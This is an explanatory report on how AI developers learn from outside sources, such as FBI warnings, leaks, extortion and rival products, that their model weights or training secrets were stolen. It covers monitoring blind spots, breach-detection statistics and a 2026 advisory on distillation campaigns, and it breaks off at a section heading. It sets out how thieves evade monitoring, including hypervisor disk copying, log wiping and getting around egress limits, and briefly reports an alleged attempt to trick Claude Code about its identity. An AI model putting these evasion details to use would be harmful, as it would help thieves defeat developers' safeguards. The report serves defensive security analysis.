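# How AI developers learn from outside signals that their models or secrets were stolen

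## What can be stolen, and why a developer's own monitoring can miss it

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend heavily on making them and keep much of the result secret. Most of what they keep secret is information, which an intruder or an employee can copy. A developer may catch the copying through its own logs and alerts. It may also learn of the theft from outside, such as when the FBI calls, the file turns up on a file-sharing site, a criminal asks for money, or a rival releases a model that behaves oddly like the developer's own. An outside signal is evidence of theft that first appears, or that someone first notices, outside the developer's own monitoring. Few thefts of AI models are publicly known, perhaps because few have happened or because others have not come to light.

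### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, put the size of a leading model's weights in the terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes.

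RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model in one object: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids those costs but must still pay to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of the network before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the developer's restrictions on use and its monitoring of users no longer apply.

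Algorithmic secrets are the code, designs and know-how behind a model or its hardware, as distinct from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, uses a somewhat narrower term, "algorithmic insights", for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply to training, such as a better network design or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply after training, such as methods that use human ratings to turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Still others make a finished model cheaper or faster to run, or improve its answers. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

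Such methods are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A thief without them can still sell the method to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training from human ratings. Anyone who had obtained that technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but would have had a lasting advantage in every model they trained later.

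A stolen method is harder to discover than stolen weights because it becomes part of the thief's own work, while the weights remain recognisable at least until the thief alters them.

### What monitoring records

A thief can steal a model or source code by copying the files, which leaves the originals in place. The model still answers customers and engineers still use the code, so checking for missing files won't reveal the theft. The only evidence at the developer's end is a record of the copying, if some system made one and somebody looks at it.

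Internal monitoring consists of the developer's own logs, alerts and reviews of activity on systems it runs or rents. RAND's 2024 study sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last, with more extensive monitoring at higher levels. At the lowest level, a log shows which account opened the weights and when. At the second, the developer records every sensitive action in a store that nobody can edit and searches its network for stray copies of the weights. At the third, software looks for anomalies such as a jump in outgoing traffic or a connection that stays open unusually long.

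Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its safeguards in a May 2025 report on its security standard for more dangerous models. It collects security events in one place, analyses them automatically and runs intrusion detection on its network. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires by itself. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

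That last measure relies on the size of the weights, because moving terabytes takes either a fast connection, which stands out, or a very long time. RAND gives the example of a quota of one gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model, and 50 people together would need 20 months. But a thief can store each number less precisely or take only part of the model, so RAND advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, the 50 people would need two months. In 2025 Anthropic still called its limits preliminary. It expected only "over time" to make them tight enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected.

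### Where monitoring goes blind

The log of an authorised person copying a file looks much like the log of that person doing their job. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic promised strong controls against employees with no access to systems that process the weights. The standard put out of scope employees who had such access or could request it, employees working for a foreign state, and state hackers who target the company specifically. Anthropic had therefore not undertaken to stop these people under that standard, though its monitoring would not necessarily miss them.

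A developer's security team cannot watch a copy of a model that it does not know about. RAND's list of ways around the guarded original includes backups, snapshots saved during training, and duplicates that researchers made for brief use and then forgot. Outside organizations also hold copies. Some customers run a model on their own premises, and contractors and suppliers may hold confidential material. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to keep audit logs and meet equivalent security standards, but the first person in a position to notice a theft from a partner is an employee of that partner.

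Much of the developer's own computing may also run on rented machines. These are often virtual machines, which software called a hypervisor creates by dividing one physical computer into several that behave as if they were separate. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, publishes a yearly review of the break-ins it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers who take over the hypervisor and use it to copy a machine's virtual disk. They never log in to that machine, so its security software registers nothing. Mandiant's warning is for organisations that manage their own virtualisation. A cloud company may guard its hypervisors better than they do, but a developer that rents from one depends on it to notice this kind of theft.

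Some devices also keep no useful records. Standard security software runs on laptops and servers, but often cannot run on equipment at the edge of a network, such as the gateways through which staff connect from home. Mandiant found intruders establishing themselves on this equipment, using legitimate credentials and built-in tools so that their activity resembled ordinary administration. Some also wiped logs, and others stayed longer than the victim kept its records. In 48% of the intrusions of all kinds that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first heard of the intrusion from an outside body or the attacker.

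Developers could close many of these gaps by accepting tight restrictions on how they work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to protect weights, algorithms and the data passing through a model in use against the most capable states, and argues that they can be built with proven technology. They would have few outside connections, fixed software and strict limits on who may enter. Those conditions may suit a national security agency, but a commercial laboratory would probably struggle to do its daily research under them.

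### Why secrets are harder to contain than weights

Model weights are files, and RAND's second level of weight security keeps them only on servers, never on laptops, which prevents a whole class of attacks. A similar rule wouldn't work for algorithmic secrets, because the same training method may exist as code on developers' machines, in an internal document, in slides for management, and in the memories of the people who devised it. A thief needs only one of these, and the developer has to monitor each in a different way.

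Limits on outgoing traffic also can't catch every stolen insight, because while some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, others fit into a few sentences. Short insights can be important too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Participants in their 2025 workshop said an insight that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

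The study draws on 20 specialists in AI research and security and lists 44 methods of attack. Most come from the earlier work on weights, but six are specific to insights, including drawing staff out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and obtaining what former employees know. The experts judged that even an amateur could exploit a former employee. They worried most about people in general, including staff who accidentally give something away at a conference. A company's logs record none of this. These are expert judgements, not counts of real thefts, so they show where informed people expect leaks but not how often leaks happen.

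Algorithmic secrets may be just as hard to spot once the thief uses them. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from a model's answers or speed, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. A rival that uses the same method may also have invented it independently, as often happens when many laboratories work on the same problem.

### The four steps of an outside signal

Where internal monitoring fails, the developer depends on a chain of events that it mostly does not control.

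1. The theft leaves a trace outside the developer's systems. The thief posts the file, offers it for sale, talks about it, builds a product with it, or stores it on a server that somebody else can see into.
2. Someone notices the trace and understands that it points to a theft.
3. The news reaches the developer, and reaches a person there who can act on it.
4. The developer confirms that the material is its own and that somebody took it.

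The total delay, from the copying to the confirmed theft, is the sum of the time that each step takes:

total delay = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄

The chance that the developer ever finds out by this route is a product, because a failure at any step ends the chain:

chance of discovery = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p here is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Suppose every step works 70% of the time, which sounds respectable. Then the chance of discovery is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Three thefts in four stay hidden. To bring the whole chain up to 70%, each step would have to succeed about 91% of the time. (The 70% is invented for the sake of the sum, and real figures for stolen AI models do not exist.)

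The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If only one theft in ten leaves any outside trace, then even perfect reporting and confirmation reveal at most one theft in ten. The total delay depends mostly on the slowest step. If a thief keeps a stolen file private for a year before it appears, the developer learns of the theft at least a year late, even if a researcher spots the file within an hour.

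One theft can also produce several signals. If two independent routes each had a 24% chance of revealing a theft, together they would reveal about 42% of thefts. Real routes are seldom independent, though, because a thief careful enough to avoid one is likely to avoid others.

| Source of the signal | What it reveals | Which thieves it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Government warning | An intruder's presence or plans, often without a list of what left | State and criminal hackers whom an agency already watches |
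| Journalists, security researchers, suppliers | Exposed data, or a break-in at a company that holds the developer's material | Careless intruders, and those who reach many victims through one supplier |
| Weights that appear online | The file itself | Leakers who want others to have it |
| Extortion demand or criminal leak site | A claim of theft, usually with a sample | Criminals who want money |
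| Tip, new employer or prosecution | A named person and some of what they took | Current and former employees |
| A rival's similar model or product | A resemblance, which may have an innocent cause | Competitors who use the material in public |
| Decoy or hidden mark | That someone touched a planted file, or where a marked copy came from | Anyone who takes the bait or passes on a marked copy |

Most of these routes depend on the thief doing something conspicuous, such as publishing, demanding money, changing jobs or selling a product. An intelligence service that copies a model and runs it on its own closed computers does none of these things. Of the routes in the table, that leaves the developer with little besides a government warning or a well-placed decoy to reveal the theft. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had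 never become public. This suggests that publicly known cases over-represent thieves who act conspicuously, but it doesn't show how often developers remain unaware of a theft, because some victims may have learned of the attacks privately.

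## How often victims learn of intrusions from outsiders, and how late

Nobody keeps statistics on stolen AI models, so the closest evidence comes from break-ins at companies in general. The most detailed source is Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers the targeted attacks that the firm's staff investigated in 2025. They spent more than 500,000 hours working for clients in over 16 industries. Technology companies accounted for 17% of the investigations, more than any other industry, but Mandiant has no separate category for AI developers.

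### Who finds the intrusion

In 52% of the 2025 cases, the victim found the first evidence itself, through a security alert or an employee who reported something suspicious. An outside body, such as a police force, a security company or a business partner, told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%, usually with a ransom note. Among ransomware cases alone, the attacker told the victim in 44%. In 2024, victims found 43% of intrusions themselves, outside bodies reported 43%, and attackers announced 14%.

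One good year doesn't establish a trend, because the share of cases in which victims learn of an intrusion from outsiders varies widely. In 2011, the first year of Mandiant's series, it was 94%. It fell to 38% by 2017, rose to 63% in 2022, and was 48% in 2025. Regional figures vary even more. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the share fell from 59% to 40% in a single year, while in the Americas it rose to half. Defenders are unlikely to have become that much better or worse in a year. A change in the mix of cases that reached Mandiant seems a likelier explanation. The evidence supports an estimate of roughly half, but not one much more precise.

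### How long it takes

Dwell time is the time from an intruder's first access to the detection of the intrusion. The median in 2025 was 14 days. It was 9 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 days when they learned of it from an outsider. Those outsiders include attackers, who announced themselves after a median of 7 days because they wanted to be paid, and outside organizations, which took a median of 26 days to notify the victim.

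| Year | Share of victims told by an outsider | Median dwell time, all cases | Found by the victim | Reported by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 94% | 416 days | no figure | no figure |
| 2015 | 53% | 146 days | 56 days | 320 days |
| 2018 | 41% | 78 days | 50.5 days | 184 days |
| 2020 | 41% | 24 days | 12 days | 73 days |
| 2022 | 63% | 16 days | 13 days | 19 days |
| 2024 | 57% | 11 days | 10 days | 11 days |
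| 2025 | 48% | 14 days | 9 days | 25 days |

Outsiders mostly report intrusions that the victim's own monitoring has missed, and those tend to be better hidden. Even outsiders who report very quickly would therefore have a worse record than the victim's own alarms, so the gap between the last two columns is not evidence that outsiders are slow.

The fall from 416 days to 14 is real progress, though some of it probably comes from the spread of ransomware, because its users reveal themselves on purpose. There is still a long tail. In 2025 about 12% of intrusions went on for more than six months before anyone noticed, and 6% for more than a year. (In 2018, 32% had lasted more than six months.)

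Spies and North Korean IT workers stay far longer than other intruders, with a median of 122 days for each. The IT workers get hired under false or stolen identities and send their earnings to the regime, and several lasted more than a year. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median between 2024 and 2025 largely to these two kinds of intruder. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it encountered in 2025, up from 8%, and one backdoor favoured by a suspected Chinese group stayed in place for an average of 393 days.

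For an AI developer worried about a foreign intelligence service, four months is a better estimate of the delay before discovery than two weeks. Even four months is an underestimate, because it includes only spies who were caught.

### A second set of figures

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives much longer times. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. These organisations took an average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. The average time to identify a breach was 191 days in 2017, so it fell by only 5% while Mandiant's median fell from 101 days to 14. The latest edition of IBM's report covers 602 breaches up to February 2026. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson,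 gives the average time to identify and contain a breach as 247 days, up from 241. This was the first rise in five years.

Part of the gap between 14 days and 181 comes from the choice of average. IBM uses the mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, while Mandiant uses the median, which they barely affect. Mandiant also publishes the share of its cases in each band of dwell time, from under a week to over five years. If every case were at the bottom of its band, the mean would be about 45 days, three times the median, so the true mean must be higher than that. But for the mean to reach 181 days, nearly every case would have to be at the top of its band, so the two sources probably do disagree.

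They also count different things. Mandiant investigates deliberate attacks and works from forensic evidence. IBM relies on what staff say about their own organisation's breach, and 49% of the breaches it studied began with human error or a technical failure, such as a database left open. In such cases, nobody may be looking for an intruder. But both report that in-house security teams have lately been finding a larger share of incidents themselves.

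IBM's figures are more useful than Mandiant's on theft by employees. Organisations took an average of 194 days to identify a breach by a malicious insider, and 196 when the attacker came through a supplier. Mandiant traced only 6% of intrusions with a known starting point to insiders, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers rather than ordinary employees. If an engineer copied a training method before joining a rival, the company would seldom hire an incident-response firm such as Mandiant and would be more likely to turn to its lawyers.

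### The thefts that nobody finds

Both sources share a limitation that matters more than any difference between them. An intrusion enters the figures only after someone has discovered it.

Median detection times leave out thefts that victims never discover, so they can make detection look faster than it is. Suppose thieves steal from 100 companies, and 40 find out after 10 days while the other 60 never do. The median for the known cases is 10 days, even though most of the victims never find out.

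Now suppose a government agency gets much better at spotting stolen data and alerts 50 of the 60 unaware companies, each 300 days after the theft. Ninety of the 100 victims now know, up from 40, which is a large improvement. But the recorded median rises from 10 days to 300, because late discoveries now outnumber early ones. A rise like the one Mandiant recorded in 2025 could therefore mean that spies were hiding for longer, that there were more of them, or that investigators were catching spies they would previously have missed.

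The same problem affects the discovery shares. A developer whose monitoring has failed needs to know how likely it is that somebody outside will tell it. The 48% does not answer that question, since it is a share of discovered intrusions and the developer's situation is one where its own defences have found nothing. The relevant calculation divides the intrusions that outsiders reported by all those that the victims missed:

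chance of an outside signal = reported by outsiders ÷ (reported by outsiders + never discovered)

For every 100 intrusions that come to light, outsiders report 48. The answer then depends entirely on how many stay hidden, which nobody knows.

| Hidden intrusions for every 100 discovered | Chance that an outsider reports one the victim missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 of 48, or 100% |
| 50 | 48 of 98, or 49% |
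| 150 | 48 of 198, or 24% |
| 900 | 48 of 948, or 5% |

The third row matches the example above, in which 60 of 100 thefts stay hidden. All four rows are consistent with everything Mandiant has published.

Mandiant's data cover only its clients, which also skews the results, though it is hard to guess in which direction. The data leave out companies that spot an intruder quickly and deal with it alone, which would make outsiders look more important than they are. But they also leave out companies that ignore a warning or cannot afford an investigator.

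Most of the cases may not involve the kind of theft that worries an AI developer. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. In many of these, the intruders took passwords and technical information to help them move further into the network, and in others they took customer records. IBM's respondents said that intellectual property was stolen or exposed in 33% of breaches.

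### Why dwell time is not discovery delay

Dwell time measures how long an intruder went unnoticed. A developer whose weights were stolen cares more about discovery delay, the time between when they were first copied and when the developer learns of it. Either can be much longer than the other.

An intruder might enter a network in January, spend five months looking for the weights, copy them in June and be caught a week later. The dwell time is more than five months, but the discovery delay is one week. In another case, the security team might remove an intruder after two weeks and conclude from incomplete logs that nothing had been copied. If the weights appear on a file-sharing site a year later, the dwell time is still two weeks, but the discovery delay is about a year. When an employee copies files they have permission to open, there is no intruder and so no dwell time, however long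 the employer takes to find out.

The second of these cases is plausible. Mandiant describes a ransomware attack in which the intruders encrypted the victim's network logs along with its servers, and investigators then struggled to determine whether any data had been stolen. Lost records can also make dwell time look too short. Mandiant counts from the earliest evidence of malicious activity, and many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the count may start too late if the records of the intruder's first steps are gone.

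Even a short dwell time can be long enough for an intruder to steal a model. Copying a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Over nine days, the median dwell time when victims discover the intrusion themselves, it takes only about 10 megabits per second, a speed available on home broadband. Over the 122 days typical of espionage, less than one megabit per second is enough. Unless the developer limits outgoing traffic very tightly, an intruder who can reach the weights may have finished copying them long before a typical victim notices anything.

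### Thefts that the victim keeps quiet

Public lists of thefts also leave out those that the victim knows about but does not announce. The best-known example in AI is a break-in at OpenAI in early 2023, which the New York Times revealed in July 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser was among the papers that reprinted the article, under the title *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

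A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. According to the Times's two anonymous sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. By that account, the hacker stole algorithmic secrets but not model weights. The Times did not report how OpenAI noticed, so it is unclear whether internal monitoring or an outside signal revealed the breach.

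OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board of directors, but they did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement body. OpenAI had never publicly reported the breach before the New York Times wrote about it (Fortune, 2024), about 15 months after the staff meeting. The news came out only because people who knew about the incident talked to a reporter.

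According to the same sources, the executives kept quiet for two reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security. The first reason would apply to most thefts of algorithmic secrets, because training methods contain no personal details. If other developers reason the same way, the public will hear about stolen customer records far more often than about stolen research. The second reason depended on OpenAI's own judgement of who the hacker was, which it made without consulting the FBI.

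A count of known thefts from AI companies at the end of 2023 would have missed the OpenAI theft, although everyone at the company's April meeting had heard about it. Mandiant's figures are less likely to miss such cases because the firm removes its clients' names before publication, so a victim can be counted without publicly admitting anything.

OpenAI may have had a further incident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher there, said in a podcast interview that he had written a memo criticising the company's security and that a "major security incident" followed a few weeks later, as Transformer reported in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The Times took him to be alluding to the 2023 break-in, but an OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had dealt with that break-in, and informed its board, before Aschenbrenner joined.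 Either he was describing a later incident that OpenAI has not made public, or one of the two accounts is wrong about the order of events.

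## Warnings from governments

OpenAI chose not to tell the FBI about its 2023 break-in, but in many other cases the FBI tells the company. The bureau and its partner agencies typically identify hacking victims during their own investigations, and many victims don't know they were hacked until an agent contacts them with what is called a victim notification. An agency may have watched an intruder for months, so it can expose a spy who never publishes or sells what they took, though it may also have reasons not to tell the victim.

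### From the evidence to the phone call

Agencies usually come across a company's stolen data during other work. Police may seize a server that criminals rented and find files from dozens of companies on it. An intelligence service may intercept messages in which hackers discuss a target. Investigators helping one victim may notice that the intruder's tools were also connecting to computers elsewhere. When a warning comes therefore depends on the investigation rather than the theft. If thieves fill a server in January and police seize it in December, no warning based on that server can come before December.

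Investigators then have to work out whose data it is. This is harder for model weights than for contracts, which usually name their owner, because a weights file is mostly numbers. Unless the file names identify the developer, an investigator might have to run the model or compare it with an original that the developer keeps secret. Leads from intelligence agencies can be harder to trace to a victim because those agencies can mask the names and internet addresses of American organisations in their reports. The need to protect victims' identities delayed some warnings, according to the 2019 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process* by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

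In a hacking case, the FBI treats the owner or operator of the computer an intruder broke into as the victim, and notifies them. It may therefore not notify a developer that rents its computers or whose supplier holds its files. The developer would then depend on the supplier to pass the news on.

At the time of the audit, an FBI unit called CyWatch then rated how serious the incident was and sent it to a supervisor at headquarters, who decided whether to warn the victim. Justice Department guidelines require investigators to notify victims of crime unless doing so would interfere with an investigation, and the FBI's policy for hacking cases tells agents to consider a warning even then. There can be strong reasons to wait. A victim that suddenly changes every password may alert the hackers that someone is watching them, which could end an interception or endanger an informant.

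The FBI often asks victims for permission to observe the intruder in their network, because this produces intelligence. One agent told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he avoided registering victims in the case system because registration would trigger a letter about their legal rights, which he feared would upset fragile monitoring agreements. Victims may refuse to be monitored, and a developer with an intruder close to its weights would have good reason to, because the intruder could copy files during the monitoring.

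Once headquarters approves, one of the FBI's 56 field offices delivers the warning. Agents prefer to visit in person if they don't already know the company, and they need to find someone there who can act. In one case the auditors reviewed, the FBI notified the wrong contact. In another, a different company had bought the victim between the intrusion and the warning.

Classification then limits what the agent can say. Intelligence that the FBI receives from other agencies is almost always classified Secret or higher, and most companies employ few people cleared to hear it. Agents therefore ask for a "tear-line", a less classified passage that they can share. They told the auditors that a useful warning includes the affected internet addresses, the dates, and some trace of the attack that the victim can search for in its logs. The FBI might know that a foreign intelligence service has a copy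 of a model but be allowed to tell the developer only that one machine contacted a suspicious address on a certain day, leaving the developer to discover the rest.

### How late the warnings come

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General wanted to measure the time between an agency first observing a threat and the victim hearing of it, but the FBI's records were too poor, so its average is unknown. The FBI's tracking system held 20,803 notifications by December 2017. At least 61 were dated before the incident they described was discovered. Of 31 field agents interviewed, 29 did not use the label that would have entered a notification into the system automatically, and five had never heard of it. In one national security case, about two thirds of the notifications that the auditors checked were missing.

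The remaining evidence is testimony from 14 organisations that had received warnings. Half said that at least one warning had come too late, or with too little detail, to be useful. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and it excludes organisations that were never warned. However, FBI staff at headquarters and in the field agreed that timeliness was a problem.

One company learned of an intrusion from a government agent nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company struggled to find logs from that far back and had to hire an outside firm. A developer that deletes its logs after 90 days, as many organisations do, could be told exactly when an intruder was present and still never learn whether the intruder took the model weights.

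The audit covers 2014 to 2017, and the FBI planned to replace the tracking system in 2019, so performance may have improved since then. Mandiant's 26-day median for outside notifications in 2025 also suggests that many warnings now arrive sooner, though that figure combines governments with other outsiders.

### Programmes built for speed

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, has a faster scheme for warning victims of ransomware. Ransomware gangs usually spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt it. Security researchers and internet companies that spot the early signs tell CISA, and its regional staff try to reach the victim before the encryption starts. CISA reported more than 1,200 of these pre-ransomware notifications in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024.

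CISA's scheme can warn victims quickly because the evidence is usually unclassified, extortion gangs reuse recognisable tools, and nobody gains by waiting. A theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service might meet none of these conditions. The scheme could still help a developer if the thief were an extortion gang, or if spies used the same servers and tools as criminals.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also removes some of the delay, through a free service called Early Warning. Organisations that join register their internet addresses, domain names and a contact in advance, so nobody has to work out whose address is affected or whom to call. The centre compares the addresses and domain names with information from its own and commercial sources and sends an alert when something matches, such as a registered machine communicating with a server that controls malicious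 software. Because the service can only match what an organisation has listed, it would not detect a stolen model on someone else's server, and it could miss a break-in at a contractor or on rented machines whose addresses the developer never registered.

### Citrix, 2019

On 6 March 2019 the FBI told Citrix, an American company whose software lets employees reach their office computers remotely, that it had reason to believe international cyber criminals had entered the company's internal network. Citrix announced this two days later. It said the FBI thought the intruders had probably used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that no single account shows many failed attempts.

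At that stage Citrix could say only that the hackers might have downloaded business documents, and it did not know which ones. Its investigators later found that the intruders had been in the network on and off from 13 October 2018 until 8 March 2019. When the FBI called, they had had access for 144 days, a little longer than the 122-day median that Mandiant recorded for spies in 2025.

The investigation ended in July 2019, over four months after the call. Citrix concluded that the intruders had mainly taken business documents from a shared drive and another drive connected with its consulting work, and had not compromised its products. The FBI had told Citrix about the intrusion and its probable method, but Citrix had to find out for itself what had been taken, which it could do because enough evidence had survived. If a developer lost a training method in the same way, a competitor or foreign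 state would have been reading it for months by the time of the call, and the developer would then wait months more to learn which documents had been taken.

### The advisory of September 2026

The most detailed public warning about AI developers' secrets is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory (AA26-251A) that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. It concerns distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model, not stolen weights.

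The agencies named six Chinese companies and accused them of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, "since at least late 2024". They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The table lists their allegations. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the details for Z.AI.

| Company | Period | American models named | Alleged use |
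|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini, 4 Nano, 5; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; Grok 4 | R1 and V3 models: reasoning, legal work, writing, acting through software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, 4o, 4o mini, 5, 5 Codex, 5 Pro, oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Image and Pro, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi models, including K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
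| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus, Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen models: programming, customer service, images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | M2 model: reasoning, programming |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex, 5.2 | Step 4 model: programming, acting through software tools |
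| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The evidence mostly describes the companies' behavior. According to the agencies, they bought access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their systems automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies also said that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds more from the advisory, including accounts with similar registration and payment details that sent thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

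These claims are specific, but outsiders cannot check most of them, and some of the details are puzzling. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, yet both are on the list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, and later versions of R1 and V3 may explain part of the mismatch, but not the stated end date. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. None of this refutes the main accusation, but it suggests that the agencies compiled the lists loosely.

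They were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also distinguishes awareness from direction, and reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

China's embassy in Washington called the US accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development", according to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026). In ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength and urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims,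 vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. This is an overstatement, but readers do have to take much of what the agencies said on trust.

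### How much the developers already knew

A warning is most useful to an AI developer when it contains something the developer did not know, but much of this one probably came from the developers themselves. In February 2026, seven months before the warning, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives about DeepSeek the same month, and in June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used some 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The two developers had publicly named four of the six companies before the agencies did.

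The advisory also repeats two claims from Anthropic's February statement, that MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. SecureWorld points out that the agencies also relied on industry disclosures to describe networks that ran tens of thousands of fake accounts at once. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers distillation among other misuse, Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

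This is to be expected, because distillation requests arrive at the developer's own servers, where its internal monitoring can best detect them. An intelligence agency cannot see them unless the developer or a cloud company gives it access.

Other parts of the advisory are harder to trace to a developer's logs. Anthropic can see an account asking Claude thousands of programming questions, but not which model the customer trains on the answers. Yet the agencies linked Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to Kimi K2. They also described central systems that chose among American models and suppliers by price and availability. They may have learned this from intercepted communications or people inside the companies, or inferred it from the traffic and similarities between the models. No single developer could have produced the whole list, because the campaigns targeted models from Anthropic,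 OpenAI, Google and xAI.

In a case like this, a government can probably help most by combining reports from several developers. A reseller that sends a modest number of requests to each of four developers might look harmless to each but suspicious to someone who sees the total. In April 2026 the White House said it would share information about foreign distillation attempts with American AI companies, Security Management reported. The agencies also urged developers, cloud companies and resellers to share more with one another, but according to SecureWorld they did not say who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have.

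### Warnings about stolen weights

No government is publicly known to have told an AI developer that its model weights were stolen. The closest equivalent is a general alert from Google. On the day of the advisory, its threat intelligence group reported that hackers with various motives had targeted "proprietary AI models and source code", and it listed model weights among the assets that attract spies and extortionists, according to Egypt Independent.

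The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. The agencies could publicise the distillation campaigns because the developers had already done so, and because a public warning might help other companies block the same resellers. A government would more likely warn a company about stolen weights in private. It might want to protect the source that revealed the theft, and the company might not want its customers, investors or rivals to know. The FBI had recorded more than 20,000 notifications by the end of 2017, and the public heard about very few of them. The Citrix call became known because Citrix announced it.

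## Reports from journalists, security researchers and suppliers

A government agency usually learns of a theft by watching the thief. Journalists and security researchers more often find the material itself publicly accessible on the internet or hear from someone who knows what happened. Suppliers, the companies that store a developer's data or run its models, find out when intruders break into their systems. In 2026, AI companies and their customers received important news from all of these sources.

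### Why outsiders see what the owner misses

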